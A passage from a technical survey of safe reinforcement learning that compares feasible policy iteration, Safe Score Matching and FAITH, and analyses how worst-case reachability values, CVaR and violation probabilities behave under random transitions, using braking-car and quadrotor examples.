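*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) comes from the group that developed the feasibility theory discussed earlier, and its main algorithm avoids the multiplier. The algorithm extends policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The aim is a guarantee for every intermediate policy as well as the last one.

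They represent the region with a feasibility function F^π, which has to be at most zero exactly where π is feasible. It must also be the fixed point of a backup that is a contraction and never lowers its output when its input rises. V_h fails this test without discounting because its backup is not a contraction, and with discounting because of the sign errors in doomed states. Yang and colleagues offer two functions that pass, both built from a cost c(s) of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

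- The cost value function is the discounted sum Σ γ^t c(s_t).
- The constraint decay function is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or 0 if there never is one. Its backup is c(s) + (1 − c(s))γF(s').

Both are zero exactly on the feasible region for any γ below 1. Each round of the algorithm then has three steps:

1. Compute the reward value V^π of the current policy.
2. Compute F^π, which gives the policy's feasible region.
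3. Update the policy. Outside the region, choose the action that makes F^π lowest after one step. Inside it, choose the action with the highest reward value among those that lead to another state in the region.

If a car always brakes at 4 m/s², its feasible region at 20 m/s begins at a gap of 50 m. At 30 m, the third step picks the action that delays the crash longest, which is full braking (if two rates tie, it picks the harder one). The new policy brakes fully until the car has slowed to about 8.9 m/s with 10 m left, where braking at 4 m/s² is enough. The car is then inside the old region, and the policy can seek reward as long as the car stays there. At 20 m/s, one round has extended the feasible region from 50 m almost to the limit of 25 m. The first round still forbids coasting at exactly 50 m, because the next state would lie outside the old region, but the second round can allow it.

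The region cannot shrink under this update. From any state in the old region, the new policy stays in that region and so never breaks the constraint. Outside the old region, the update can only lower F. Yang and colleagues prove this monotonic expansion.

They also prove that F converges geometrically. After k rounds, the largest difference between the current F and the best possible one is at most γ^k times the initial difference. For the constraint decay function, the initial difference is at most 1. If the policy would still crash N steps after starting from a feasible state, then γ^N ≤ γ^k, so N ≥ k. After k rounds, the policy therefore stays safe for at least k steps from every feasible state.

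The reward guarantee is weaker. The values converge at the same rate to at least the best result that a policy can achieve while staying inside the initial region. This guarantees nothing if the first policy has no feasible states, but it becomes useful once a later policy with a reasonably large region is taken as the starting point. All these proofs assume finitely many states, deterministic transitions and exact updates in every state.

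The version for continuous tasks gives up part of this. It learns the constraint decay function with a network and treats values below 0.1 as feasible, since a network rarely outputs exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a state where a violation is inevitable in 230 steps has a value just below 0.1, so it would count as feasible even if the network were perfect. Yang and colleagues argue that the threshold is valid when avoiding a violation for some finite time is enough to avoid it forever.

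They tested the algorithm on four low-dimensional control tasks, with three training runs per method. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, all from feasible starting states:

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
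| Proximal policy optimization with a multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Soft actor-critic with a barrier function | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Planner that ignores the constraint | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

The last row shows that the constraints matter in these tasks. The zeros in the first row are encouraging, but they come from few starting states; on the first three tasks, the percentages are consistent with grids of only 23 or 24 starts. The method's reward was close to that of a planner with a long look-ahead, used as the reference for optimal control. On lane keeping, soft actor-critic with a multiplier earned slightly more reward, also without violations.

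Yang and colleagues describe the violations as near zero on four high-dimensional navigation tasks from Safety Gym. They report strictly zero violations only on the small problems, where they could also compare the learned regions with the largest feasible ones and see the learned regions grow.

### Safe Score Matching and FAITH

Two methods from September and October 2026 maximize reward inside the feasible region and reduce harm outside it, as RCRL does, but change how the policy learns. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) addresses the case in which a car can pass an obstacle on either side, so the safe actions form two separate groups. A policy that outputs one average action with random spread around it may aim between the groups, straight at the obstacle. *Safe Score Matching* instead uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several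 small steps and can keep both options.

The training target depends on the state's learned violation value, V_h. When V_h ≤ 0, actions with Q_h ≤ 0 have target probabilities proportional to exp(αQ), so higher reward makes them more likely, and all other actions have zero probability. When V_h > 0, the probabilities are proportional to exp(−βQ_h), regardless of reward. The constants α and β set how strongly the policy prefers better actions. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change to an action most increases its target probability.

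Choosing the wrong target can train the agent to pursue reward in a state where it can no longer avoid a violation. Li and colleagues show that if the critic's error is at most ε, this can be prevented by training for reward only where the critic's value is −ε or lower. They don't know ε, and they kept the threshold at zero in their experiments.

Over five training runs with a velocity limit, Safe Score Matching broke the limit in an average of 0.0 steps per episode on a walking task and 0.5 on a swimming task. RCRL can be unstable in the same comparison. On the walking task, its average reward was 5,014 with a standard deviation of 3,781, against 2,754 ± 13 for Safe Score Matching. It broke the limit in an average of 392 steps per episode, and two of its five runs broke it at almost every step. On a quadrotor task, Safe Score Matching had the lowest tracking error but classified the fewest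 starting states as safe. RESPO, which also learns a violation probability, classified more states as safe, and a larger share of those classifications were correct.

Li and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics throughout and list this as a limitation. They name probabilistic and robust versions of the safety value as next steps.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, separate the two goals completely. A task policy proposes an action and learns from reward alone. A second network, the safety filter, changes the proposal before the robot carries it out. The filter learns to minimise

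‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ max{Q_h(s, a) + δ, 0},

where δ is a safety margin. If the proposal is safe, the second term is zero and the filter leaves it alone. If some other action is safe, a large λ moves the result toward the nearest one. If no action is safe, the second term dominates and the filter looks for the action with the smallest worst violation.

For the action with the lowest Q_h, the first term is at most D², where D is the largest distance between any two actions. The filter's choice therefore has a Q_h at most D²/λ above the minimum. For a car that can brake at 0 to 8 m/s², setting λ = 100 keeps Q_h within 0.64 m of the minimum.

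Zhang and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, the best task policy reaches the same reward as the best safe policy. The learned filter isn't perfect, and they claim no formal guarantee for it. The method also still needs a safety weight, λ, although it is now used in a different place. On a simple task with a point on a line, the full method was safe in every episode from a feasible start, but with λ at a quarter of its usual maximum it was safe in only 0.01% of them. RCRL varied widely between three training runs on this task as well, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to its competing updates of policy and multiplier. As with the walking task, the designers of a rival method did the rerun.

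The main test uses a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that must keep every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. While walking, the robot succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes and earned 97% as much reward as an unfiltered policy, which succeeded in 80%. A simpler barrier-function filter was equally safe but earned less reward.

In a harder version, something pushes the robot at the start of each episode. The robot stayed out of the area in 85.5% of episodes with FAITH and 84.5% with the best barrier filter. This difference is only slightly larger than the standard error, which is about 0.8 percentage points if episodes are independent. Under strong pushes, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person.

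FAITH assumes that the dynamics are unknown but deterministic. The pushes don't test this assumption, because they come at the start and vary the starting conditions rather than the later transitions. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical robot, but they report no safety statistics for those runs and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

### When the worst moment has passed

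All of these methods need a training signal for states outside the feasible region, and V_h can give a weak one because it records only the worst moment. Suppose h along a trajectory is −1, +2, −1, +3, −1. If the agent learns to avoid the first violation, V_h from the start remains +3, whereas the sum of the violations falls from 5 to 3. The +2 affects V_h from the start only once the agent has learned to avoid the +3, so if the +3 is unavoidable, V_h from the start provides no signal for avoiding the +2.

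V_h still has an advantage over a cost of 0 or 1 because it measures margins. A car that can no longer avoid a crash therefore gets a useful signal before the impact, since braking harder lowers its V_h.

Once the worst violation has arrived, an agent that only minimises V_h has no incentive to return to the band. Suppose the quadrotor is at a height of 1.8, which is 0.3 above its ceiling. The largest h from now on is 0.3, the present value, whether it descends at once or hovers there forever. Discounting leaves the two values equal, since (1 − γ) × 0.3 + γ × 0.3 is still 0.3.

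The outcome depends on how each method treats the tie. RCRL chooses among the tied actions by reward, which in the quadrotor task often favours positions outside the band. FAITH's filter passes on the tied action closest to the proposal, so the choice again depends on reward. Safe Score Matching gives all tied actions the same probability. Li and colleagues state that their rule for infeasible states is "not a recovery guarantee".

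In Zhang and colleagues' point-on-a-line task, the limits are at −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. With exact values and a very large λ, a point at rest at 1.15 would therefore stay there. Its peak violation would be 0.15 whether it stayed or returned within the limits, so the peak violations they report do not show whether a point returned.

This is not a defect for every constraint. After a collision, there may be no safe state to return to, and the right goal is to make the impact as mild as possible. Where returning matters, the cost value function from feasible policy iteration provides the missing incentive. At γ = 0.99, its value is 100 for staying outside the constraint forever, but about 9.6 for violating it for ten steps and then staying safe. The constraint decay function, which Yang and colleagues use in their continuous experiments, does not provide this incentive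 because it equals 1 in every state that violates the constraint.

But a sum of zeros and ones doesn't measure severity. It is lower for three steps at h = +10 than for ten steps at h = +0.1, even though the three steps would be worse if h measured how far a robot arm had pushed into a person. A sum of graded violations would be lower for the ten mild steps, but a policy that minimizes it can still commit one severe violation to avoid a long series of mild ones.

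## What "worst case" can mean when the next state is random

With deterministic transitions, a fixed policy produces one trajectory from each state, and V_h is the largest value of h along that trajectory. If transitions are random, the policy can produce many trajectories from the same state, and the largest h can differ between them. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues therefore call V_h "not well defined" for stochastic dynamics.

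M is still the largest h on a trajectory, but it is now a random variable. To decide whether a state is feasible, a designer has to reduce the distribution of M to one number, and different ways of doing this can give different answers.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. With probability 0.95 the road is dry, and full braking stops the car in 25 m. With probability 0.05 the road is wet, and stopping takes 50 m. The driver can't tell which it is and brakes fully in either case, so M is −5 on a dry road and +20 on a wet one.

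### Four summaries of the same risk

- The largest possible value is the smallest number that M has no chance of exceeding. Mathematicians call it the essential supremum. For the car it is +20, however rare wet roads are.
- The mean weights each value by its probability, which gives 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 20 = −3.75.
- The violation probability φ is the probability that M is above zero, here 5%.
- The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs contains all the wet ones and an equal number of dry ones, so the CVaR is (20 − 5)/2 = +7.5.

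Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, apply CVaR to the largest violation on a trajectory. Their general formula is

CVaR_α(M) = min over t of { t + E[max(M − t, 0)]/α }.

For the car, the minimum is at t = −5, where the formula gives −5 + (0.05 × 25)/0.1 = 7.5. The CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and rises toward the largest possible value as α shrinks. The car's CVaR reaches +20 at α = 0.05, because the average then includes only wet runs.

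Each extra metre of gap lowers M by one metre on both roads. The mean, the CVaR and the largest possible value then also fall by one metre, so we can work out the smallest gap that each requirement accepts:

| Requirement | Value at a gap of 30 m | Smallest accepted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value at most 0 | +20 | 50 m |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 0 | +7.5 | 37.5 m |
| Mean at most 0 | −3.75 | 26.25 m |
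| Violation probability at most 1% | 5% | 50 m |
| Violation probability at most 5% | 5% | 25 m |

A car that meets the CVaR requirement can still crash. At a gap of 37.5 m, it stops 12.5 m short of the wall on a dry road but needs 12.5 m more than the gap on a wet one, and these average to zero over the worst tenth of runs. However, CVaR_α(M) ≤ 0 does guarantee that the violation probability φ is at most α. If M were positive in more than a fraction α of runs, the worst fraction α would contain only positive values, so its average would be positive. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) contains a similar result. The converse is false, since the car at 30 m has a violation probability of only 5% but a CVaR of +7.5.

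The violation probability ignores how bad a violation is. If the wet car needed 31 m to stop instead of 50 m, φ would still be 5%, but the CVaR would fall from +7.5 to −2. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) prefer CVaR partly for this reason in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*. In the 2019 paper's example, a stormwater pond overflows when the water is more than 5 feet deep, and a slight overflow matters much less than a flood. The designer can also allow a little overflow by requiring the CVaR to stay below some positive number r, as in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021). But CVaR is harder to optimise, because the best action can depend on what has already happened as well as on the current state.

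### Why a negative mean certifies nothing

With deterministic transitions, only the sign of V_h determines the feasible region. A designer can therefore stretch or cap h freely, as long as the value in each state keeps its sign. With random transitions, this can change the sign of the mean. Here are four constraint functions for the same car at the same gap of 30 m:

| Constraint function h | M on a dry road | M on a wet road | Mean |
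|---|---|---|---|
| Metres past the wall | −5 | +20 | −3.75 |
| The same, with safe margins capped at 1 m | −1 | +20 | +0.05 |
| The same as the first, with violations multiplied by 5 | −5 | +100 | +0.25 |
| −1 if safe, +1 if not | −1 | +1 | −0.90 |

All four functions describe the same safe set, and the violation probability is 5% in every row. Capping the margins is reasonable, since it hardly matters whether a car stops 1 m or 5 m short of the wall, but the cap makes the mean positive.

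The mean of M can be negative even if nearly every run breaks the constraint. If M is +1 in 99 runs out of 100 and −100 in the remaining run, the mean is −0.01, because the large margin in that one run outweighs the violations in the other 99.

The sign of the CVaR also depends on how we scale h. But under any scaling, a CVaR of zero or less guarantees a violation probability of at most α. The mean is the CVaR with α = 1, so a mean of zero or less gives no useful bound on the violation probability.

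With a suitable h and threshold, a constraint on the mean of M can limit the violation probability φ. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues show this with an h that is +½ where the constraint is broken and −½ elsewhere. The mean of M is then φ − ½, so requiring it to be at most p − ½ means requiring φ ≤ p. A threshold of zero would accept violation probabilities of up to 50%.

Another option is to set h to zero wherever the constraint holds. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RESPO, defines h this way. Safe runs can then no longer offset violations, and the mean of M is zero only if the violation probability is zero. This makes the mean reliable, but it brings back the strict requirement that violations have zero probability.

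### Noise that can reach any state

RESPO defines the feasible region of a policy as the set of states with φ = 0. Under some common noise models, this region is empty. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian, with no absolute limit on their size.

Suppose that from every state, under every action, the noise has some chance of carrying the system into any region of the state space, including the region where the constraint is violated. Then the next state violates the constraint with positive probability, so φ(s) > 0 for every state s and every policy. Even the largest feasible region is therefore empty.

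The probabilities in this argument can be extremely small. Suppose a car is parked 1,000 m from the wall, and the model adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to its position at each step. The car reaches the wall in one step only if the error is at least 100,000 standard deviations. Written as a decimal, the probability of that has about two billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Because it is still above zero, the parked car is not in the feasible region.

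In the objective of reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), reward counts only inside the largest feasible region. With this noise that region is empty, so reward would never count during training. The largest possible value of M doesn't help either, because it is the highest h anywhere in the state space, whatever the agent does, and so can't show which action is safer.

### Small risks over a long time

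A small risk at each step can add up to near certainty. Suppose that in every safe state, whatever the agent does, the next state breaks the constraint with probability at least ε. To survive t + 1 steps, the agent has to survive t steps and then survive one more:

P(safe for t + 1 steps) = P(safe for t steps) × P(next state safe, given that the first t were) ≤ P(safe for t steps) × (1 − ε).

Over T steps, the probability of survival is therefore at most (1 − ε)^T. The steps need not be independent, because the risk at each step is at least ε whatever happened before. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds at ten steps per second, the bound is about 37%. After 10,000 steps it is below 0.005%. The bound approaches zero as T grows, so over an infinite horizon a violation occurs with probability 1.

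Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an example with a much larger risk. A controller picks a number, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is added, and the result has to lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is always 0, but about 32% of steps still fail, so only about 2% of runs last ten steps without a failure.

This argument works only if the risk is at least some fixed ε > 0 in every safe state. If the risk is positive everywhere but can get arbitrarily close to zero, an agent may be able to keep moving to safer states. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states that under unbounded noise a system leaves its safe set in finite time with probability 1. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives additive Gaussian noise as a case where the probability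 of staying safe forever is zero. These claims hold for bounded safe sets but not for all unbounded ones. In an unbounded set, a violation can be unlikely even though no state has φ = 0. Suppose a car starts 5 m from the wall and drives away from it at 1 m per step, with a Gaussian error of 1 m per step. The chance that it ever ends a step past the wall is less than 1 in 20,000.

An agent can also be safe forever if it reaches a region that the noise cannot make it leave. If the car on the possibly wet road stops before the wall and stays there, it can no longer hit the wall, which is why its violation probability is 5% for all time instead of 100%. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) uses the term absorbing for a set in which every state leads back into the set with probability 1. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, if the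 safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that region without a violation.

In some settings, a system has a chance of staying safe forever only if it can do so even under the worst disturbances. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove this in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* for a system with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise with a known limit, where every disturbance within the limit is possible. Under these conditions, some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. The earlier *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives the same intuition,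 that a process can stay in a set only if the set contains an "attractor".

### Choosing a horizon, a tolerance or a noise bound

If an agent can't be guaranteed to stay safe forever, a designer can require it to stay safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − p. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros took this approach in *On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization* (2011). Their example is a swimmer who has to reach an island before a river with a random current carries him over a waterfall. They ask from which starting points he can succeed within a given time with at least a given probability. Cosner and colleagues also use a finite horizon. They argue that even with bounded noise, an infinite-horizon guarantee can't distinguish between levels of risk.

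Mestres and colleagues show how to divide a total risk p among the steps. If the controller keeps the next state safe with probability at least 1 − δ in every safe state, it survives T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. It is therefore enough to have

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

At ten steps per second, a total risk of 1% over 100 seconds allows about 1 in 100,000 per step. Over an hour, it allows only 1 in 3.6 million. The rule also requires every safe state to have an action that is safe enough. The braking car does not meet this requirement if we define the safe set by the gap alone, because no action is safe at 20 m/s and one metre from the wall. The designer first has to shrink the safe set to account for the stopping distance, which is the problem that V_h was meant to solve.

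A short horizon can make a doomed state look safe, as a short look-ahead can in planning. For the car at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the violation probability is zero over one second and 100% over two. A guarantee for one period also weakens over repeated periods. A 95% guarantee for each 100-second period becomes a guarantee of about 60% over ten periods, and only if each period starts in a state that the guarantee covers.

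The designer also has to decide whether the tolerance applies to each starting state separately or to the average over starting states. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, average over both random starting states and random transitions, so a policy can meet the tolerance while always failing from a few starting states. The same is true of the expected-cost limit in a CMDP. The guarantee from Mestres and colleagues holds for each safe starting state separately.

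A designer can assume a limit on the noise and require zero violations within it, instead of tolerating a small probability of violation. For example, if tyres on an icy road always provide at least 4 m/s² of braking, a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 50 m. If the noise can exceed the assumed limit, however, the guarantee holds only over a limited time and with some accepted probability of violation. Suppose a controller withstands all noise of up to five standard deviations. Gaussian noise exceeds this limit about once in 1.7 million steps, so the controller stays safe for an hour with probability at least 98%. With a limit of four standard deviations, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the hour is only about 10%.

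Over an infinite horizon, a tiny change in the noise limit can reverse the worst-case answer. Suppose a point on a line must stay between −1 and 1, and the controller can move it by up to 0.1 per step. If the noise also moves it by at most 0.1, the controller can always cancel the noise and keep the point safe forever. If the noise can reach 0.11, it can outweigh the controller by 0.01 per step, and some run of bad luck will eventually push the point out. Starting near the centre, this takes at least 89 steps during which the noise averages more than 0.1 in the same direction. If the noise is spread evenly over its range, such a run would never happen on a real machine, but the probability of staying safe forever still drops from 100% to zero.

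The same sensitivity makes an infinite horizon difficult for learned models. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* points out that a bound on one-step error does not generally extend to an infinite horizon. Suppose a parked car never rolls into the wall, but a learned model gives it a one-in-a-million chance of doing so at each step. The model's violation probability is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps, but over an infinite horizon it is 1, when the true probability is 0.

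### For and against zero tolerance

Recent methods often keep the strict definition. The safety-filter paper *FAITH*, which assumes deterministic dynamics, defines the feasible region as the states where V_h* ≤ 0. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same condition. The second paper's formula draws actions at random from the policy but treats the largest h as a single number, which is ambiguous if different runs from the same state can have different maxima.

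The strict definition has a practical advantage for learning because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. One observed violation rules out an action, whereas estimating the probability of a violation takes many trials. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) presents an algorithm that finds all unsafe state-action pairs in a finite expected number of steps, if the agent explores enough. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, show that an agent can identify the feasible policies without knowing the reward, so it could reuse what it has learned about safety when the task changes. But seeing no violations is much weaker evidence than seeing one, because an outcome with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials.

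A zero-tolerance guarantee also holds for any length of time. If every state in a region leads back into the region with certainty, an agent that starts there is as safe after a million steps as after one. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can't set a meaningful tolerance above zero. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues accept worst-case assumptions in that situation, provided the resulting cautious policy is still useful.

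A safety guarantee can hold with certainty and still allow some violations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent has to keep its total damage below a budget in every run. A limit of 1 on average damage would allow 100 units of damage in one run out of 100, which a per-run budget forbids unless it is that large. The agent has to track the damage so far, and some environments require a minimum budget.

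The main objection is that zero tolerance excludes too much. Ganai, Gong and colleagues call the strict definition "too conservative and impractical", because even the best policy has some chance of a violation in much of the state space. Ma and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee perfect safety when the dynamics are unknown. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues object to planning for the worst disturbance every time, since most storms do not cause major floods.

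The strict definition can exclude a lot even when the noise is bounded, as the icy road example shows. On that road, braking is weak (4 m/s²) with probability 0.1 in each tenth of a second. At 20 m/s and a gap 5 mm short of 50 m, the car hits the wall only if all 50 braking steps are weak, which has a probability of 10^−50. This state is unsafe under the strict definition but safe under any tolerance of at least 10^−50. If keeping 50 m of road clear is easy, the designer can use the strict definition and avoid estimating probabilities. In dense traffic, a car that must keep this gap may never be able to change lanes, so some tolerance is hard to avoid.

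## Why the worst-case backup goes wrong with random transitions

When transitions are random, suppose we keep the safety Bellman equation but replace the value of the single next state with an average over next states. The result is not the mean of M, the largest h on a trajectory, and can be far below it. In the paper that introduced RESPO, Ganai and colleagues argue that the recursion behind RCRL does not directly apply to random transitions.

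### Two places for the average

For a fixed policy and deterministic transitions, V(s) = max{h(s), V(s')}. If s' is random, the average E over next states can go inside the maximum or outside it:

- inside: V_in(s) = max{h(s), E[V_in(s')]}
- outside: V_out(s) = E[max{h(s), V_out(s')}]

Suppose the system starts in state A, where h = 0, so the constraint just holds. From A it moves with equal chance to B or C. In B, h is −1 and stays there forever. In C, h is also −1, but afterwards it becomes +1 forever with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays at −1 forever. We can work out the values backward:

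1. B has a value of −1 under both backups.
2. The average value after C is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. Since h = −1 is never above the values that follow, both backups give C a value of 0.5.
3. At A, the inside backup averages −1 and 0.5, which gives −0.25, and then takes the maximum with h = 0. The result is 0.
4. At A, the outside backup takes the maxima before averaging. They are max{0, −1} = 0 and max{0, 0.5} = 0.5, so the result is 0.25.

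To find the true mean, we follow whole trajectories. M is 1 if the system goes through C and then breaks the constraint, which happens with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. On every other trajectory the largest h is 0, its value at the start, so the true mean of M is 0.375.

| Quantity at A | Value |
|---|---|
| Inside backup | 0 |
| Outside backup | 0.25 |
| True mean of M | 0.375 |
| Largest possible M | 1 |
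| Violation probability | 37.5% |

The inside backup classifies A as feasible under the usual rule that a state is feasible if its value is at most zero, although 37.5% of trajectories from A violate the constraint. In the backup's average, the margin of 1 in B cancels the violations after C. But a trajectory through B has already been at h = 0, so its M is 0 and it has no margin to offset violations on other trajectories.

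The outside backup corrects this mistake at A but not at C. It gives C a value of 0.5 by counting the safe quarter of outcomes as −1. For a trajectory that came through A, those outcomes should count as 0, so C should be worth 0.75.

Discounting hardly changes the picture. At γ = 0.99, the inside value of A is still 0 and the outside value is 0.24.

### Why both errors are optimistic

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For the maximum, we can show this directly. Whatever the random number X turns out to be, max{h, X} is at least h and at least X. Its average is therefore at least h and at least E[X], so

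max{h, E[X]} ≤ E[max{h, X}].

To compare the backups with the true mean, let V_in,k and V_out,k be the results of applying each backup k times, starting from h. Let U_k(s) be the true mean of the largest h over the first k + 1 states, starting from s. At k = 0, all three equal h(s). Now suppose that, for some k, V_in,k ≤ V_out,k ≤ U_k in every state.

1. The inside backup gives max{h(s), E[V_in,k(s')]}, which is at most max{h(s), E[V_out,k(s')]} by assumption. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most E[max{h(s), V_out,k(s')}], the result of the outside backup.
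2. Let M' be the largest h over the k + 1 states that begin with s'. For any given s', Jensen's inequality shows that the average of max{h(s), M'} is at least max{h(s), U_k(s')}, and so at least max{h(s), V_out,k(s')}. Averaging over s' gives U_(k+1)(s) ≥ V_out,(k+1)(s).

The order therefore holds for every k. All three quantities rise with k, so if h is bounded it also holds in the limit:

V_in(s) ≤ V_out(s) ≤ E[M].

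If the agent chooses actions, the same order holds for the lowest values it can achieve. Discounting lowers the values further, so its error adds to this one.

The two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal when all possible next values lie on the same side of h(s). This is true for the braking car because, as long as it never reverses, the gap never grows and h never falls, so no next value is below h(s). Both backups then give the exact mean of M, such as the −3.75 on the possibly wet road, so a test on the braking car would not reveal the problem. The errors appear in systems that approach a limit, move away and may approach it again, such as a car in traffic.

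A signal that is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise also avoids the problem, and Ganai and colleagues use it to write an exact recursion for the violation probability φ.

### The backups as stopping games

We can also read the three quantities as the value of a game. An observer watches the trajectory, may stop it once, and receives a payoff equal to h at that moment, so a high h is good for the observer.

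If the observer knows only the present state, it gets h(s) by stopping and, on average, E[V(s')] by continuing, where V(s') is the value of the game from the next state. The better choice is worth max{h(s), E[V(s')]}, which is the inside backup, so V_in(s) is the highest average payoff that any stopping rule can achieve. At A, the observer gets 0 by stopping and −0.25 on average by continuing, so it stops at once and never reaches the violation.

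An observer who can see one state ahead does better. At A, this observer stops and takes the 0 if the next state is B, and continues if it is C. This earns 0.25 on average, the same as the outside backup. An observer who knows the whole trajectory in advance stops at its highest point and earns 0.375 on average, which is the mean of M. More foresight can't reduce the payoff, which gives the inequality again. Safety depends on the trajectory's highest point, because a violation does the same damage whether or not an observer could have predicted it.

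*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of optimal stopping to interpret a related value that combines reward and safety. One step of the proof swaps the order of choosing the best stopping rule and averaging over next states. This is valid because a stopping rule uses only what has already happened, so we can choose the best rule for each next state and join them into one rule for the whole trajectory. The same swap fails for M because "stop when h is at its highest" requires knowing the future, so it is not a stopping rule.

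### How misleading the values can be

Suppose h is 0 at state A and then permanently becomes +1 with probability 0.9 or −10 with probability 0.1. The average of the next values is −0.1, so the inside backup gives A a value of 0. A appears feasible even though 90% of trajectories from it violate the constraint.

The outside backup gives 0.9, which is correct. But it also fails if we insert a state with h = −10 between A and the gamble. This state has a value of −0.1 under both backups, so A gets a value of max{0, −0.1} = 0, although the correct value is still 0.9. The backup at A uses only the next state's value, which already averages over the gamble's outcomes.

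If h has known limits, the values still give some information about φ. Suppose that h is never below −m and that every violation has an h of at least v. In the stopping game, the observer can wait for a violation and give up after T steps if none has occurred. If φ_T is the probability of a violation within those T steps, this rule earns at least

φ_T × v − (1 − φ_T) × m,

and V_in is at least as large. If V_in(s) ≤ 0, it follows that φ ≤ m/(m + v). With m = v = 1, the limit is 50%, and with m = 10 and v = 1, it is 91%. The same limits apply to the outside backup and the true mean, since both are at least V_in.

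A designer can tighten the limit by lowering the threshold. If a state counts as feasible only when its value is at most −m + p(m + v), every feasible state has a violation probability of at most p. For m = v = 1 and p = 1%, the threshold is −0.98. A state's value is never below its h, so this rule rejects every state with h above −0.98, including states from which a violation is impossible.

The errors also change which action looks safest. Suppose an agent at A can choose either the original gamble on B and C or another action, after which h becomes +1 with probability 10% and otherwise stays at 0. The inside backup gives the gamble a value of 0 and the other action 0.1, so the agent chooses the gamble, even though its chance of a violation is 37.5% and the other action's is 10%.

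The outside backup ranks these two actions correctly, at 0.25 and 0.1, but it can rank other pairs wrongly. It gives a value of 0.5 to an action that leads straight to C, and 0.6 to an action that leads to +1 with probability 60% and otherwise to 0. The agent therefore chooses C, where the chance of a violation is 75%.

### What an agent learns from single samples

Each temporal-difference update uses one observed next state s', so without discounting its target is max{h(s), V(s')}. Over many visits the estimate moves to the average of these targets, which is the outside backup. At A, half of the targets are 0 and half are 0.5, so the estimate settles at 0.25. Discounting also gives the outside version, because multiplying by γ and adding (1 − γ)h(s) leaves the average outside the max.

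An agent whose theory uses the inside backup therefore learns estimates that are more cautious than the theory predicts, but still more optimistic than the mean of M.

To approach the inside backup, the learner can draw n next states for the same state and action and average their values before taking the maximum. For state A, the average target is then:

| Next states per target | Average target at A |
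|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.019 |
| Exact inside backup | 0 |

A simulator can supply these samples if it can return to a saved state, but a physical robot usually can't, because it never returns to exactly the same state.

No formula that uses a fixed number n of sampled next states gives the correct average for every transition probability. Let p be the probability that A leads to C. The inside backup at A is then max{0, 1.5p − 1}, which is flat up to p = 2/3 and rises after that, so it has a kink at p = 2/3. The average result of any formula that uses n samples is a polynomial in p, which has no kinks, so it can't match the inside backup for every p. Methods that draw a random, unbounded number of samples can avoid this obstacle in principle, but standard temporal-difference learning doesn't work that way.

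### The unbiased-target assumption

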